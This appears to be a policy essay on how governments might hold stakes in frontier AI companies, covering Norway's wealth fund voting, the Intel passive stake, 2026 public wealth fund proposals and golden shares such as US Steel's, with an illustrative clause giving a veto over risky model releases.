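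Norges Bank Investment Management has voted on many AI proposals. It opposed both of those at Amazon in 2025. Its record was more mixed in 2026, as its published ballots for Alphabet and Meta show. At Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, it supported every shareholder proposal.

| Meeting | Proposals the fund supported | Proposals the fund opposed |
|---|---|---|
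| Amazon, 2025 | An independent audit of warehouse working conditions | An outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks; a report on the use of external data to build AI |
| Meta, 2026 | A data protection assessment of AI chatbots; a report on human rights checks; one vote per share | A report on the use of external data to build AI; a report on linking executives' pay to child safety |
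| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on customer data privacy; an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation; one vote per share | Making the audit committee responsible for AI risks; a report on the use of external data to build AI |
| Palantir, 2026 | An outside assessment of human rights checks; a human rights impact report; a report on political spending | None |

All the AI proposals that the fund supported ask for information. Its guidelines rule out supporting any proposal that appears to "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods", which would probably include a proposal to delay a model. The fund also voted for every director at Alphabet and Palantir, and for all but one at Meta. It withheld its vote from John Elkann because it doubted that he had enough time for the job, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*.

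The privacy proposal at Alphabet came closest to challenging how a company sells its AI. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the proposal's backers wanted to know whether Google could see how governments used its cloud and AI products, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures were enough. The Anti-Defamation League opposed the proposal for singling out a contract with Israel. The campaign's organiser called the fund's support a significant boost, but the proposal and the nine others from shareholders all failed.

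Supervoting shares made that outcome almost certain. The founders held 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting. Most of the other shareholders at both companies voted for one vote per share and lost. Founders' votes are not the only reason proposals fail, though. At Alphabet, the proposal to make the audit committee responsible for AI won only 3.7 percent of the vote. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 7.6 percent in 2026.

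A company can also keep a proposal off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, but four went to a vote anyway. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, stopped reviewing such exclusions, and none of the seven proposals Amazon challenged went to a vote.

The Norwegian fund's position on human rights seems to have moved. In late 2025 it voted against a proposal that Microsoft assess its human rights checks, which followed reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance, according to Skjeseth's *Norway* (2025). The proposal won over 26 percent of the vote and is on the ballot again on December 8, 2026, according to its supporters at Investor Advocates for Social Justice in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). By June 2026 the fund was backing similar proposals at Meta and Palantir. ThePrint's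 *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) attributes the Palantir votes to growing politicisation and pressure from the Norwegian public. The fund says its vote depends on how much each company already discloses. If public opinion did change, a fund owned by citizens might be expected to follow it.

### When Norway suspended its ethics rules

The fund's strongest sanction is to sell a company's shares and publish the reason. An independent Council on Ethics used to recommend such exclusions to the central bank. In August 2025, on the council's advice, the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli military had used in the Palestinian territories. The same reasoning could have forced it to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's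 ethics rules* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reported that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared the fund would have to sell technology shares worth up to $230 billion.

On November 4, 2025, Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to change its pension fund's rules, and the council's work on exclusions stopped. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* objects that a large enough company is now safe from exclusion whatever it does. The criticism is fair, because the more a fund's returns depend on a few AI companies, the less credible its threat to sell its shares in them. An American fund that paid citizens dividends out of AI shares would have a worse version of this problem because it would own little else.

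In this episode, voters' representatives also corrected an owner quickly and in public. Parliament debated the change and recorded its vote, and a committee then spent a year reviewing the rules. In October 2026 the committee proposed that the central bank should normally try to influence a company before selling, and that the bank alone should decide which measure to use, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The council would still assess companies, and the fund would still publish its exclusions and its reasons. News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that the government will make its own proposal after a public consultation. Several parties have already attacked another of the committee's ideas, which would let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons.

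### Studies of state ownership

Economists have compared state-owned and private companies for decades, and they usually find that private ones are more profitable. Boardman and Vining (1989), in *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments*, studied the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States, using 1983 figures. After adjusting for differences such as industry and country, they found that state-owned companies were less profitable and less productive than private ones, and that companies with both state and private owners did no better than fully state-owned ones.

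Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh (1994), in *The Financial and Operating Performance of Newly Privatized Firms*, compared 61 companies in 18 countries before and after governments sold shares in them. Average profits rose from about 5.5 to 8 percent of sales, and employment did not fall. But governments choose what to sell and when, so some companies might have improved anyway.

These results are weak evidence about safety at an AI company. A company that delays a risky model earns less, which would count as poor performance in studies of this kind. Most of the companies studied were also in slower-moving industries, where the state had often kept prices low or protected jobs.

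Research on political interference applies better to AI companies, because it concerns politicians' motives rather than how an industry works. *Politicians and Banks* (Dinç, 2005) compared government-owned and private banks in emerging markets. In election years, government-owned banks increased their lending relative to private banks by about 11 percent of their loan portfolios. A government that controlled an AI company would have similar reasons to want a popular product released before an election, or an embarrassing one held back.

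### The release case

The Treasury, the AIG trustees and Norway are not known to have used their votes to stop a product on safety grounds. They rarely had such decisions to vote on, and their own rules required them to leave these to management. This record is good evidence that governments with votes tend not to try to stop a dangerous release, but only weak evidence that votes cannot stop one.

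If the Treasury owned 60.8 percent of an AI company and followed the principles it used at GM, it would treat the release as day-to-day management and stay out. The directors it had designated could order a delay, but only if the safety staff's warning reached them in time. At GM, a warning about a fatal defect took years to reach the board. Trustees like those at AIG would consider whether the release might reduce the value of the shares. They might well favour a delay if they feared lawsuits or a ban, but not if the harm would fall mainly on people who could not sue.

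Norway's fund would have nothing to vote on before the model's release. It could speak to the company privately, support a proposal for a report at the next annual meeting, or eventually sell its shares to an investor who might care less about safety. Its reasons would be public, and Norwegian voters could press parliament to change the fund's rules, but by then the model would already be in use.

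A government could avoid this outcome by writing an exception into its promise of restraint, such as a duty to vote out directors who release a model without hearing from the safety staff. That would leave ordinary business decisions to management and give the board a reason to ask for the staff's evidence. It would also give politicians new grounds for removing directors they disliked, so someone outside the government would have to determine whether the directors had heard from the staff.

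## Stakes without votes: public wealth funds and passive holdings

A government can own part of a company and give up any say in running it. The public then gains if the company pays dividends or the government sells its shares for more than they cost. Apart from the Sanders bill, most 2026 proposals for public stakes in American AI companies are about sharing this money. President Trump defends the idea by pointing to the passive stake the government took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

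### The Intel deal

In August 2025 the Department of Commerce agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, 9.9 percent of the company, at an average price of $20.47. It paid with $8.9 billion that the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated August 22, the department would receive 274.6 million shares when the deal closed. The other 158.7 million would stay in escrow and be released as Intel received payments under a Pentagon chip programme.

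Intel's press release describes the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. As a shareholder, the department learns about Intel's plans when other shareholders do.

The department has votes, but it promised to cast them for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others, so the stake is less neutral than "passive" suggests. If holders of 90 percent of the other shares vote, a rival group of candidates needs about 56 percent of those votes to replace Intel's directors, compared with 50 percent if the government abstained. Intel warns investors in its own filing that the promise reduces their influence. Norway's oil fund owns much smaller stakes but can vote against a board it disagrees with.

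As an exception to this promise, the department may vote as it likes on actions that would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. At an AI company, the same terms would oblige the government to vote against an outside safety review that the board opposed, but let it vote as it wished on a proposal to stop selling models to the military.

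To get the shares, the government also gave up some of its influence as a funder. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 lists the grant conditions the department dropped. Intel no longer had to share part of its projects' cash flow above set thresholds or follow workforce policies beyond what the law required. It also no longer had to reach project milestones before receiving money, so the department can't withhold a payment because a factory is behind schedule. Intel still may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and limits on expanding in certain foreign countries remain. If Intel breaks the remaining rules, the department may be able to demand repayment.

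One part of the deal does affect a business decision. The department received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at a fixed price of $20 each, but it can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. By July 2026 Intel's shares were worth about $97 each, so the government would have gained roughly $18 billion at the other shareholders' expense if Intel had given up control of the foundry. Intel's managers therefore have a strong reason not to sell it, although they still can.

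The deal has done very well financially so far. The government's position was worth more than $50 billion in May 2026, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026), and $42 billion in late July, according to Roytburg. Most of this is a gain on paper. The department could not sell any shares in the first year, and since then it has been allowed to sell only through large offerings that banks market to many investors. Trump told Fortune that the government could sell gradually.

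### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first released in April, proposes a Public Wealth Fund among ideas the company calls "early and exploratory". Gardels quotes the passage on the fund in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in the wider set of companies that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together where its first assets come from.

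Gardels also recalls a more specific proposal from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, in shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and about half after 28. Even if the fund began only as a way to share money, someone would have to decide how to vote a stake that large.

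On June 5, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the AI companies, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. His advisers disagreed about what to do with any shares. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. In 2025, the administration had dropped an earlier plan for such a fund because of concerns about the national debt.

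The choice between a fund and accounts would affect control as well as money. A fund keeps the shares together, so a later government could start voting them. Accounts spread the shares among millions of families, who would struggle to act together even if their shares had votes. Accounts would protect companies better against political interference but leave the public with almost no influence. Another drawback of using Trump Accounts to share AI's gains is that adults who lose their jobs to AI do not have these accounts.

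In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the government should make the new children's accounts permanent and eventually extend them to all working-age adults, starting with young people entering work and workers in jobs exposed to AI. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts. The framework lists AI sovereign wealth funds only as something to study in case unemployment passes its historical peaks, and it presents public ownership only as a way to share wealth. Anthropic's earlier *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of ideas from outside experts that the company did not necessarily endorse, went further and suggested that government investment could "shape the sector's behavior".

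In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company and had suggested that other American AI companies do the same. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The government got its Intel stake by converting grants that Congress had already approved, and the AI companies have no equivalent grants. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly to the idea in June.

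### What has happened since August

The US government had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026. The president's latest statement on the question came on September 28, when TIME asked why the government did not take shares in the AI companies as it had in Intel. Trump answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He ruled out nationalising them.

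Private gifts have begun to do part of what the proposals intended. The Treasury automatically opened accounts for more than 60 million children in October, bringing the total to nearly 70 million, according to Asian Journal's *Treasury creates investment accounts for 60 million more children* (2026). On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Bessent said one of the company's seven co-founders would make a large donation to the accounts. He did not give the donor's name or the amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

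In another gift, SpaceX, which owns the frontier AI company xAI, and its chief executive Elon Musk will give two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). The government adds $1,000 for children born from 2025 to 2028. Donors choose whether to give and how much, so the public gets no say over the company and no claim to further gifts.

Some Americans will also gain from AI companies through their pensions. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic long before any sovereign fund existed. The plans' gains go to teachers, police officers and other public employees, or to the taxpayers who make up any shortfall, rather than to everyone equally.

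### What a citizen would receive

A 5 percent government stake in an AI company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or $147 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the company paid 2 percent of its value in dividends each year, each person would receive about $3 a year. The table adds a larger company and a group of five companies. Its last column assumes that the government pays out 5 percent of the stake's value a year, the rate in the Sanders bill.

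| Companies in which the government holds 5% | Value of the stake | Value per person | Yearly payment per person at 2% | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $3 | $7 |
| One worth $3 trillion | $150 billion | $441 | $9 | $22 |
| Five worth $3 trillion each | $750 billion | $2,206 | $44 | $110 |

Altman's early idea for sharing AI returns combined Trump Accounts with the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Semafor. Alaska's fund invests part of the state's oil income and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, which was $1,000 per person in 2025. Alaska can afford this because its fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each. To pay every American $1,000 a year at a 5 percent payout rate, the government would need $6.8 trillion of shares. If it owned 5 percent of each company, the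 companies would have to be worth a combined $136 trillion.

Even the small payments in the table may be too optimistic for the early years. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he did not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI projected total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029 in internal documents. Without dividends, the government would have to sell shares to pay citizens, and the fund would shrink unless the share price rose enough to offset the sales.

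A $50 billion stake would provide more per person if it went only to children. It would put about $700 into each of the 70 million Trump Accounts, and that money could grow for up to 18 years. Anthropic's framework makes a similar argument for starting early, but it concedes that accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

### When the owner is also the regulator

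News of OpenAI's offer came while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). With a 5 percent stake, the government would have had a financial interest in that decision. If a delay cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, the public's stake would lose $5 billion in value.

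The government already benefits when AI companies grow, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so a 5 percent stake adds to an existing conflict of interest. But lost tax revenue appears years later and nobody can trace it to one decision, whereas a share price can fall within minutes of an announcement. Politicians also like to take credit for a stake that gains value. Trump asked Fortune about the Intel shares, "Do I get credit for it?" A president who has boasted about such a gain may be reluctant to make decisions that would lower the share price.

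Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* argues that stakes would give the government a reason to help AI companies grow, which fits Trump's preference for light regulation. Voters could also press the government to help these companies once they received payments. Alaska's governor halved the state's dividend in 2016 to close a budget gap, and two years later voters elected a successor who had promised to restore it. A president who delayed a profitable model might face similar anger if the delay visibly reduced everyone's dividend, though probably much less if the AI dividend were only a few dollars.

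The conflict can also work the other way, with regulators using their power to obtain shares. Semafor's reporter suggested that the export controls the government imposed on Anthropic's models in June might become a step towards public ownership. A company might also offer shares in the hope of gentler treatment. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a political move to win favour. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want insurance against regulation. Nobody has shown that the government traded leniency for shares. It lifted the controls at the end of June, and the two sides had reportedly not discussed a stake.

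### Three ways to reduce the conflict

A government could put its shares in a separate fund, so that the officials who review models do not manage the money. This would stop a regulator from trading on what it learns and would make it harder to offer companies leniency in exchange for shares. It would do less to restrain the politicians above both bodies, who would still gain from higher payments. Norway has this kind of separation, but its parliament still suspended the oil fund's ethics rules when they threatened the fund's technology shares. In the United States, *Slaughter* makes it harder to protect the managers of such a fund from dismissal by the president.

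Equal stakes in all the leading companies, as OpenAI suggested, would remove the government's reason to favour one of them. Delaying a single model would also cost the government less, because if customers moved to a rival, it would lose on one holding and gain on another. But a slowdown across the whole industry would cost it more, because all its holdings would fall together. That is a serious drawback if the main danger is that the companies are moving too fast as a group. Equal stakes would also require every company to agree or Congress to compel them, and the government would still have a reason to favour those companies over new rivals.

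A broad index would weaken the link further. The fund in OpenAI's paper would be fairly broad, since it would own companies that use AI as well as those that build it. A fund with shares across the whole economy has a reason to care about harm that an AI company does to others. If a model helped criminals shut down hospitals and banks, the fund would lose money on its shares in the victims.

But an index of large American companies is less diverse than it sounds. Eight technology companies with major AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500's value, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many of the other companies would also benefit from getting better models sooner. A fund given OpenAI shares would have to sell most of them to buy an index, and each sale would reduce the direct stake in AI that made the idea popular.

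Axios reports that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, would avoid the problem by taxing the companies instead. A tax on profits would still give the government an interest in their growth, but officials would have no shares to manage or share price to defend. However, the tax would raise little from companies that make losses, whereas shares can gain value before a company earns a profit. This is the best financial argument for a stake over a tax, and it depends on investors being right about future profits.

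### Keeping track of the government's shares

The government's existing shareholdings show how a stake in an AI company might be managed. Roytburg counted 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion, and lists 17 at Commerce, seven at Defense, six at the Development Finance Corporation and two at Energy. The agency figures add up to 32, perhaps because some deals involve two agencies, but nobody outside the government can check without a combined list. The announced deals are "only the tip of the iceberg", according to Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank with the fullest public record of them.

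Intel is the easiest holding to follow, because a listed company has to publish the terms of a major deal. Private companies in the portfolio, such as the chip equipment start-up xLight, file nothing with the markets regulator. The Commerce Department also announced nine deals with quantum computing companies in a single week, but Roytburg describes them as closer to outlines of terms than signed agreements. OpenAI is still private, so a stake in it could be as hard to follow as stakes in other private companies.

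Federal budget rules count a share purchase as spending and provide little means of recording the returns, according to research by William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations. No budget document shows that the value of the Intel stake rose from $8.9 billion to $42 billion. Voters would have to use company filings and press reports to work out whether the portfolio as a whole had made or lost money.

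The deals also lack clear authorisation from voters' representatives, which weakens their democratic legitimacy, as does their secrecy. Congress approved grants to chipmakers, and the administration turned them into ownership. Only the Development Finance Corporation has explicit legal power to own shares, and Congress gave it that power in 2018 for development projects abroad. Intel warned its investors that a court or a later government could find its deal unauthorised and undo it.

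Officials' own investments create another problem. Ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's purchase lifted the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his assets are in a trust managed by his children. Still, a president who can affect a company's value as regulator, customer and largest shareholder should not have a personal stake in it. A statute creating an AI fund could bar everyone who supervises the fund or reviews models from holding a personal stake in companies whose value they can affect.

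### The release case

If the government owned 5 percent of the company on the same terms as at Intel, it would have no director and no right to see what the safety staff wrote, so it might learn about their objections from a newspaper after the release. It would have no vote on the release, and it could not sell quickly in protest because it could sell only through large offerings. If other shareholders later tried to replace the directors who approved the release, the government would have to vote for those directors.

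Officials could still ask the company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6 when the government owned no shares in OpenAI. Their power comes from regulation and from the company's wish to stay on good terms with them. The shares do not increase that power, and they give officials a reason not to use it.

Warrants like those in the Intel deal could make the stake more useful. The company could agree that if it released a model against its safety staff's advice, the government could buy a large block of new shares at a low price. This would penalise existing shareholders without an official having to order a delay. But executives might press the staff not to put objections in writing, and the government would profit from the release it was supposed to discourage. A better version would rely on outside evaluators to judge the model. It would also cancel the new shares instead of giving them to the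 treasury, and require the company to pay a fine to the people it harmed.

Voters would see the share price every day but not the safety advice. If they disliked the government's silence, they could press Congress to change the terms. To comply with new federal law, the Commerce Department can amend its agreement with Intel without the company's consent, so a later Congress might be able to end the promise to vote with the board. A company therefore cannot count on the government's stake staying passive.

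## Golden shares: a veto without ownership

A golden share, often a single share, lets its owner veto specified decisions however little of the company it represents. The US government acquired its first golden share, in US Steel, two months before the Intel deal. The Intel stake, by contrast, gave the government a large part of the company but almost no say in it.

### How the veto works

The veto is a clause in the company's charter that lists decisions the company may not make without the written consent of a named holder. Directors and shareholders must follow the charter, so even a unanimous board cannot overrule the holder. The list normally includes changes to the charter itself, because shareholders could otherwise vote to delete the veto. US Steel's charter also makes any listed act void from the start if it is taken without consent.

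A golden share does not need to be worth anything. The one in US Steel cannot be sold and confers no economic benefit, according to media reports cited by the law firm Cravath. Other golden shares come with an investment. Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer amounts to about 5 percent of the company, according to the Atlantic Council.

A veto matters only when the company wants to do something on the list of actions that need the holder's consent. The holder cannot start a project, pick the chief executive or tell engineers what to work on. But careful drafting can get around this limit. US Steel may not "fail to follow" the government's recommendations on trade actions, which in effect lets the government order the company to act. A holder can also consent to a listed action in return for something the list doesn't cover.

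### What the government can veto at US Steel

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel. Under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, a committee of federal agencies reviews foreign takeovers for threats to national security, and the president can block them. President Biden blocked this one in January 2025. President Trump, who had also opposed it, let it go ahead in June on conditions that included an $11 billion investment and the golden share.

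Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the veto clause from the June 2025 charter. It covers ten decisions.

| What US Steel may not do without consent | Limits on the veto |
|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell a plant | Ends in June 2027 for the Granite City plant in Illinois and in June 2035 for the others; temporary idling and events outside the company's control are exempt |
| Reduce or delay promised investments | Applies if the company gets the necessary permits quickly |
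| Cut employees' base salaries | Ends in June 2030 |
| Sell steel at less than 85 percent of a published price index | Uses averages over six months |
| Make a major purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| Change where it gets raw materials and steel | Exempts changes meant to benefit the company or its customers |
| Take direct financial aid from the Japanese government | Exempts loans on commercial terms and research aid in Japan |
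| Ignore the government's recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | None |
| Amend the charter | Exempts changes that the security agreement provides for |

The pay clause covers only cuts to base salaries, and several other items have an end date or a numerical limit, so Techdirt overstates the veto when it describes it as covering everything from plant closures to executive pay. But the charter does not limit the reasons for refusing consent.

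### Who holds the US Steel veto

While Trump is president, the charter requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. This wording contradicts the White House's statement to reporters that the power belonged to "whoever the president is" (Euronews, 2025). A later president could still influence the veto by choosing the heads of both departments.

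In November 2025 Trump delegated the veto to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, in a *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025). The share also carries the right to appoint one director, and Trump chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. The companies had said this director would be independent. Shapiro may be independent of US Steel's managers, but he keeps the seat only as long as he works for the government and Trump allows it. By contrast, the Treasury had refused to put government employees on General Motors' board.

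### Granite City

The government first used the share within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would process fewer steel slabs at Granite City, where about 800 people worked, and more at two other plants. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the company planned to maintain the plant, so US Steel could have argued that it was not closing or idling anything. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the chief executive, Dave Burritt, that Trump was invoking the golden share. The company reversed its decision, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025).

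Accounts differ on whether this was a veto. According to Bernard (2025), in *White House confirms use of 'golden share' to intervene at Granite City*, the White House said it had stopped the plan "with the threat" of the president using the share. A *Harvard Law Review* article, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, treats the intervention as a veto that the government exercised. The difference matters for accountability, because a threat made by phone leaves no formal decision for anyone to read or challenge. No court ruled on whether the company's plan fell under the clause.

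A year later the share was affecting pay negotiations. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes labour experts who thought it helped the union, which no longer had to bargain for protection against jobs moving abroad. But the company can still move work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover. Some experts also expected the company to be more cautious about raising wages, since it now needs federal consent to change many of its plans. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share "a wild card" under a president who is not consistently pro-union.

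### Whether a court could check the veto

The *Harvard Law Review* article defends the share as more flexible than the fixed conditions the government usually imposes on foreign takeovers. A company that wants to close a plant can try to persuade the government that circumstances have changed. The article also points out that a company has to agree to a golden share, although US Steel and Nippon Steel would have lost their deal if they had refused.

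The article concludes that the share is legally secure, largely because courts have little power to review it. Section 721 bars them from reviewing a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. They can review the terms of the resulting agreement, but only for whether they address a threat the government has defined. A company can still claim that the government violated its constitutional rights. The public is in a worse position than the company because the full agreement is confidential.

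### Britain's golden shares and the European court

Britain's Conservative government created golden shares in the 1980s, when it sold state-owned companies but wanted to keep some control over them. Its golden share in the airport operator BAA let it veto the sale of an airport or the closure of the company. BAA's articles of association also stopped anyone from acquiring more than 15 percent of the voting shares. By 2003 the government held golden shares in 24 other companies, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*.

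Other European governments copied the idea, and the European Commission challenged many of them in court. EU law protects the free movement of capital, the right to invest across borders, and a government veto can deter investors even if it is never used. The European Court of Justice ruled on golden shares 18 times between 2000 and 2013 and upheld only two of the arrangements, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute.

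The European Court of Justice's reasoning is clearest in two cases it decided on the same day. One of them, *Commission v France* (2002), concerned the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval before their holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of its shares, and the minister could also stop the company from selling four subsidiaries. The court accepted that securing oil supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim. But the decree granting these powers mentioned only "the national interest", so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse. The court ruled that such wide discretion went further than the aim required.

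*Commission v Belgium* (2002) concerned a pipeline company and a gas company, and Belgium won. Its minister could oppose only decisions about strategic assets, such as selling a pipeline, or management decisions that conflicted with national energy policy. The companies had to notify the minister but did not need approval in advance, and the minister had 21 days to object to a sale. The minister had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

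Belgium's share also put two non-voting government representatives on each board. If they thought a board decision conflicted with energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight more working days. The ruling is good evidence that the design was lawful, but not that it works in a crisis, because Belgium said in 1998 that it had never used any of these powers.

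A year later the court ruled against Spain and Britain. According to the court's press release, *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), Spain's law gave judges no precise criteria for reviewing a refusal, so the right to go to court was not enough. Britain lost because it offered no public-interest justification, arguing instead that BAA's articles were a matter of private company law.

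These rulings protect investors rather than voters and do not apply in the United States. But precise criteria and judicial review also make a veto more legitimate. When an official must give reasons that a court can test, the court becomes a forum in Bovens's sense, and the public can follow how the official reached the decision. US Steel's charter meets only part of the European standard. It specifies precisely which decisions need consent but, like the French decree, does not limit the grounds for refusal.

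Many governments gave up their golden shares once they could protect the same interests in another way. France could still screen foreign investments in energy, and Britain had regulators for water and electricity. When golden shares that capped voting at 15 percent expired in those two British industries, buyers took over all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years, according to the ECGI briefing. The shares had therefore probably protected managers from takeovers as well as the public.

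### China's special management shares

China uses small stakes, known as golden shares, to influence what technology companies publish. State-backed investors typically buy about 1 percent of a company's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake carries almost no voting power among shareholders but comes with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A similar deal in 2020 with the social network Weibo gave the investor a board seat and a veto over some decisions about content and future fundraising. According to the ECGI briefing, the government acquired golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent in 2023.

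An official who holds one of three board seats can be outvoted, but can see plans early and object before the company acts. The New York Sun's *The Problem With Trump’s ‘Golden Share’ in U.S. Steel* (2025), an editorial critical of the US Steel deal, cites a Wall Street Journal report that calls the Chinese shares a "quieter form of control".

The effect of the shares themselves is hard to measure. China's regulators can already order companies to remove content and can withdraw their licences, so a company that obeys an official on its board might have obeyed a regulator anyway. Boards also rarely publish what their members object to. TikTok, which ByteDance created, has suggested that the stake affects only the Chinese business, according to Techdirt.

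American politicians have treated golden shares as a reason to distrust Chinese companies. A few months before the US Steel deal, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to remove companies with a "Chinese golden share" from American stock exchanges. If the US government held a content veto at an American AI company, it could use AI to control information, which is the danger David Sacks saw in the Sanders bill.

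### Illustration: a golden share in an AI company

The following invented clause adapts the US Steel wording to the decisions that matter most at a frontier AI company. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

> Without the holder's written consent, the company shall not:
>
> 1. release a model that exceeds a capability threshold listed in this charter;
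> 2. transfer a model's weights to anyone outside the company, except to approved data centres;
> 3. sell control of the company or nearly all its assets;
> 4. release a model covered by item 1 without sending the holder the written advice of the company's safety staff at least 21 days beforehand;
> 5. amend this clause, or do indirectly what it forbids.

The "fail to" wording in item 4 is meant to give the holder information that a veto alone would not provide. Without it, the holder might learn of the staff's objections too late. The clause still could not make the company spend more on safety research, and it would not cover the company's own use of a model before release unless the drafters added that to the list.

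The penalty in US Steel's charter would work for item 3, since a court can undo a sale. It would be much weaker for item 2, because declaring a transfer void does not delete the copies. If the company released a model through its own servers, it could switch the model off, but some harm might already have happened. The golden share's holder would therefore need to be able to get a court order before the company acted.

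Item 3 could also protect executives from being replaced, as the 15 percent limits probably did in Britain. Even a buyer who promised to run the company more safely would need the government's consent.

The government would also need a way to obtain the share. The US Steel deal depended on a foreign takeover, and Section 721 would not give the government the same bargaining power over an American company with no foreign deal to approve. Congress could require a golden share by law, or a company could offer one. Austal, an Australian shipbuilder, offered its government one in 2025, with information rights and vetoes over the company's defence business, partly as protection against a takeover.

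### The release case under two versions of the clause

Two golden shares could cover the same five items but have very different rules for giving consent. The table compares a version based on the Belgian shares with one based on US Steel's charter.

| | Statutory criteria | Personal discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of an agency named by Congress | The president, or someone the president chooses |
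| Grounds for refusal | Outside evaluators find that the model would seriously help with harms listed in the law, such as attacks on power grids | Any |
| If the holder does not reply within 21 days | The release can go ahead | The release stays blocked |
| Reasons | Published, except for dangerous details | Not required |
| Court review | A judge compares the evidence with the criteria | A judge has no criteria to apply |

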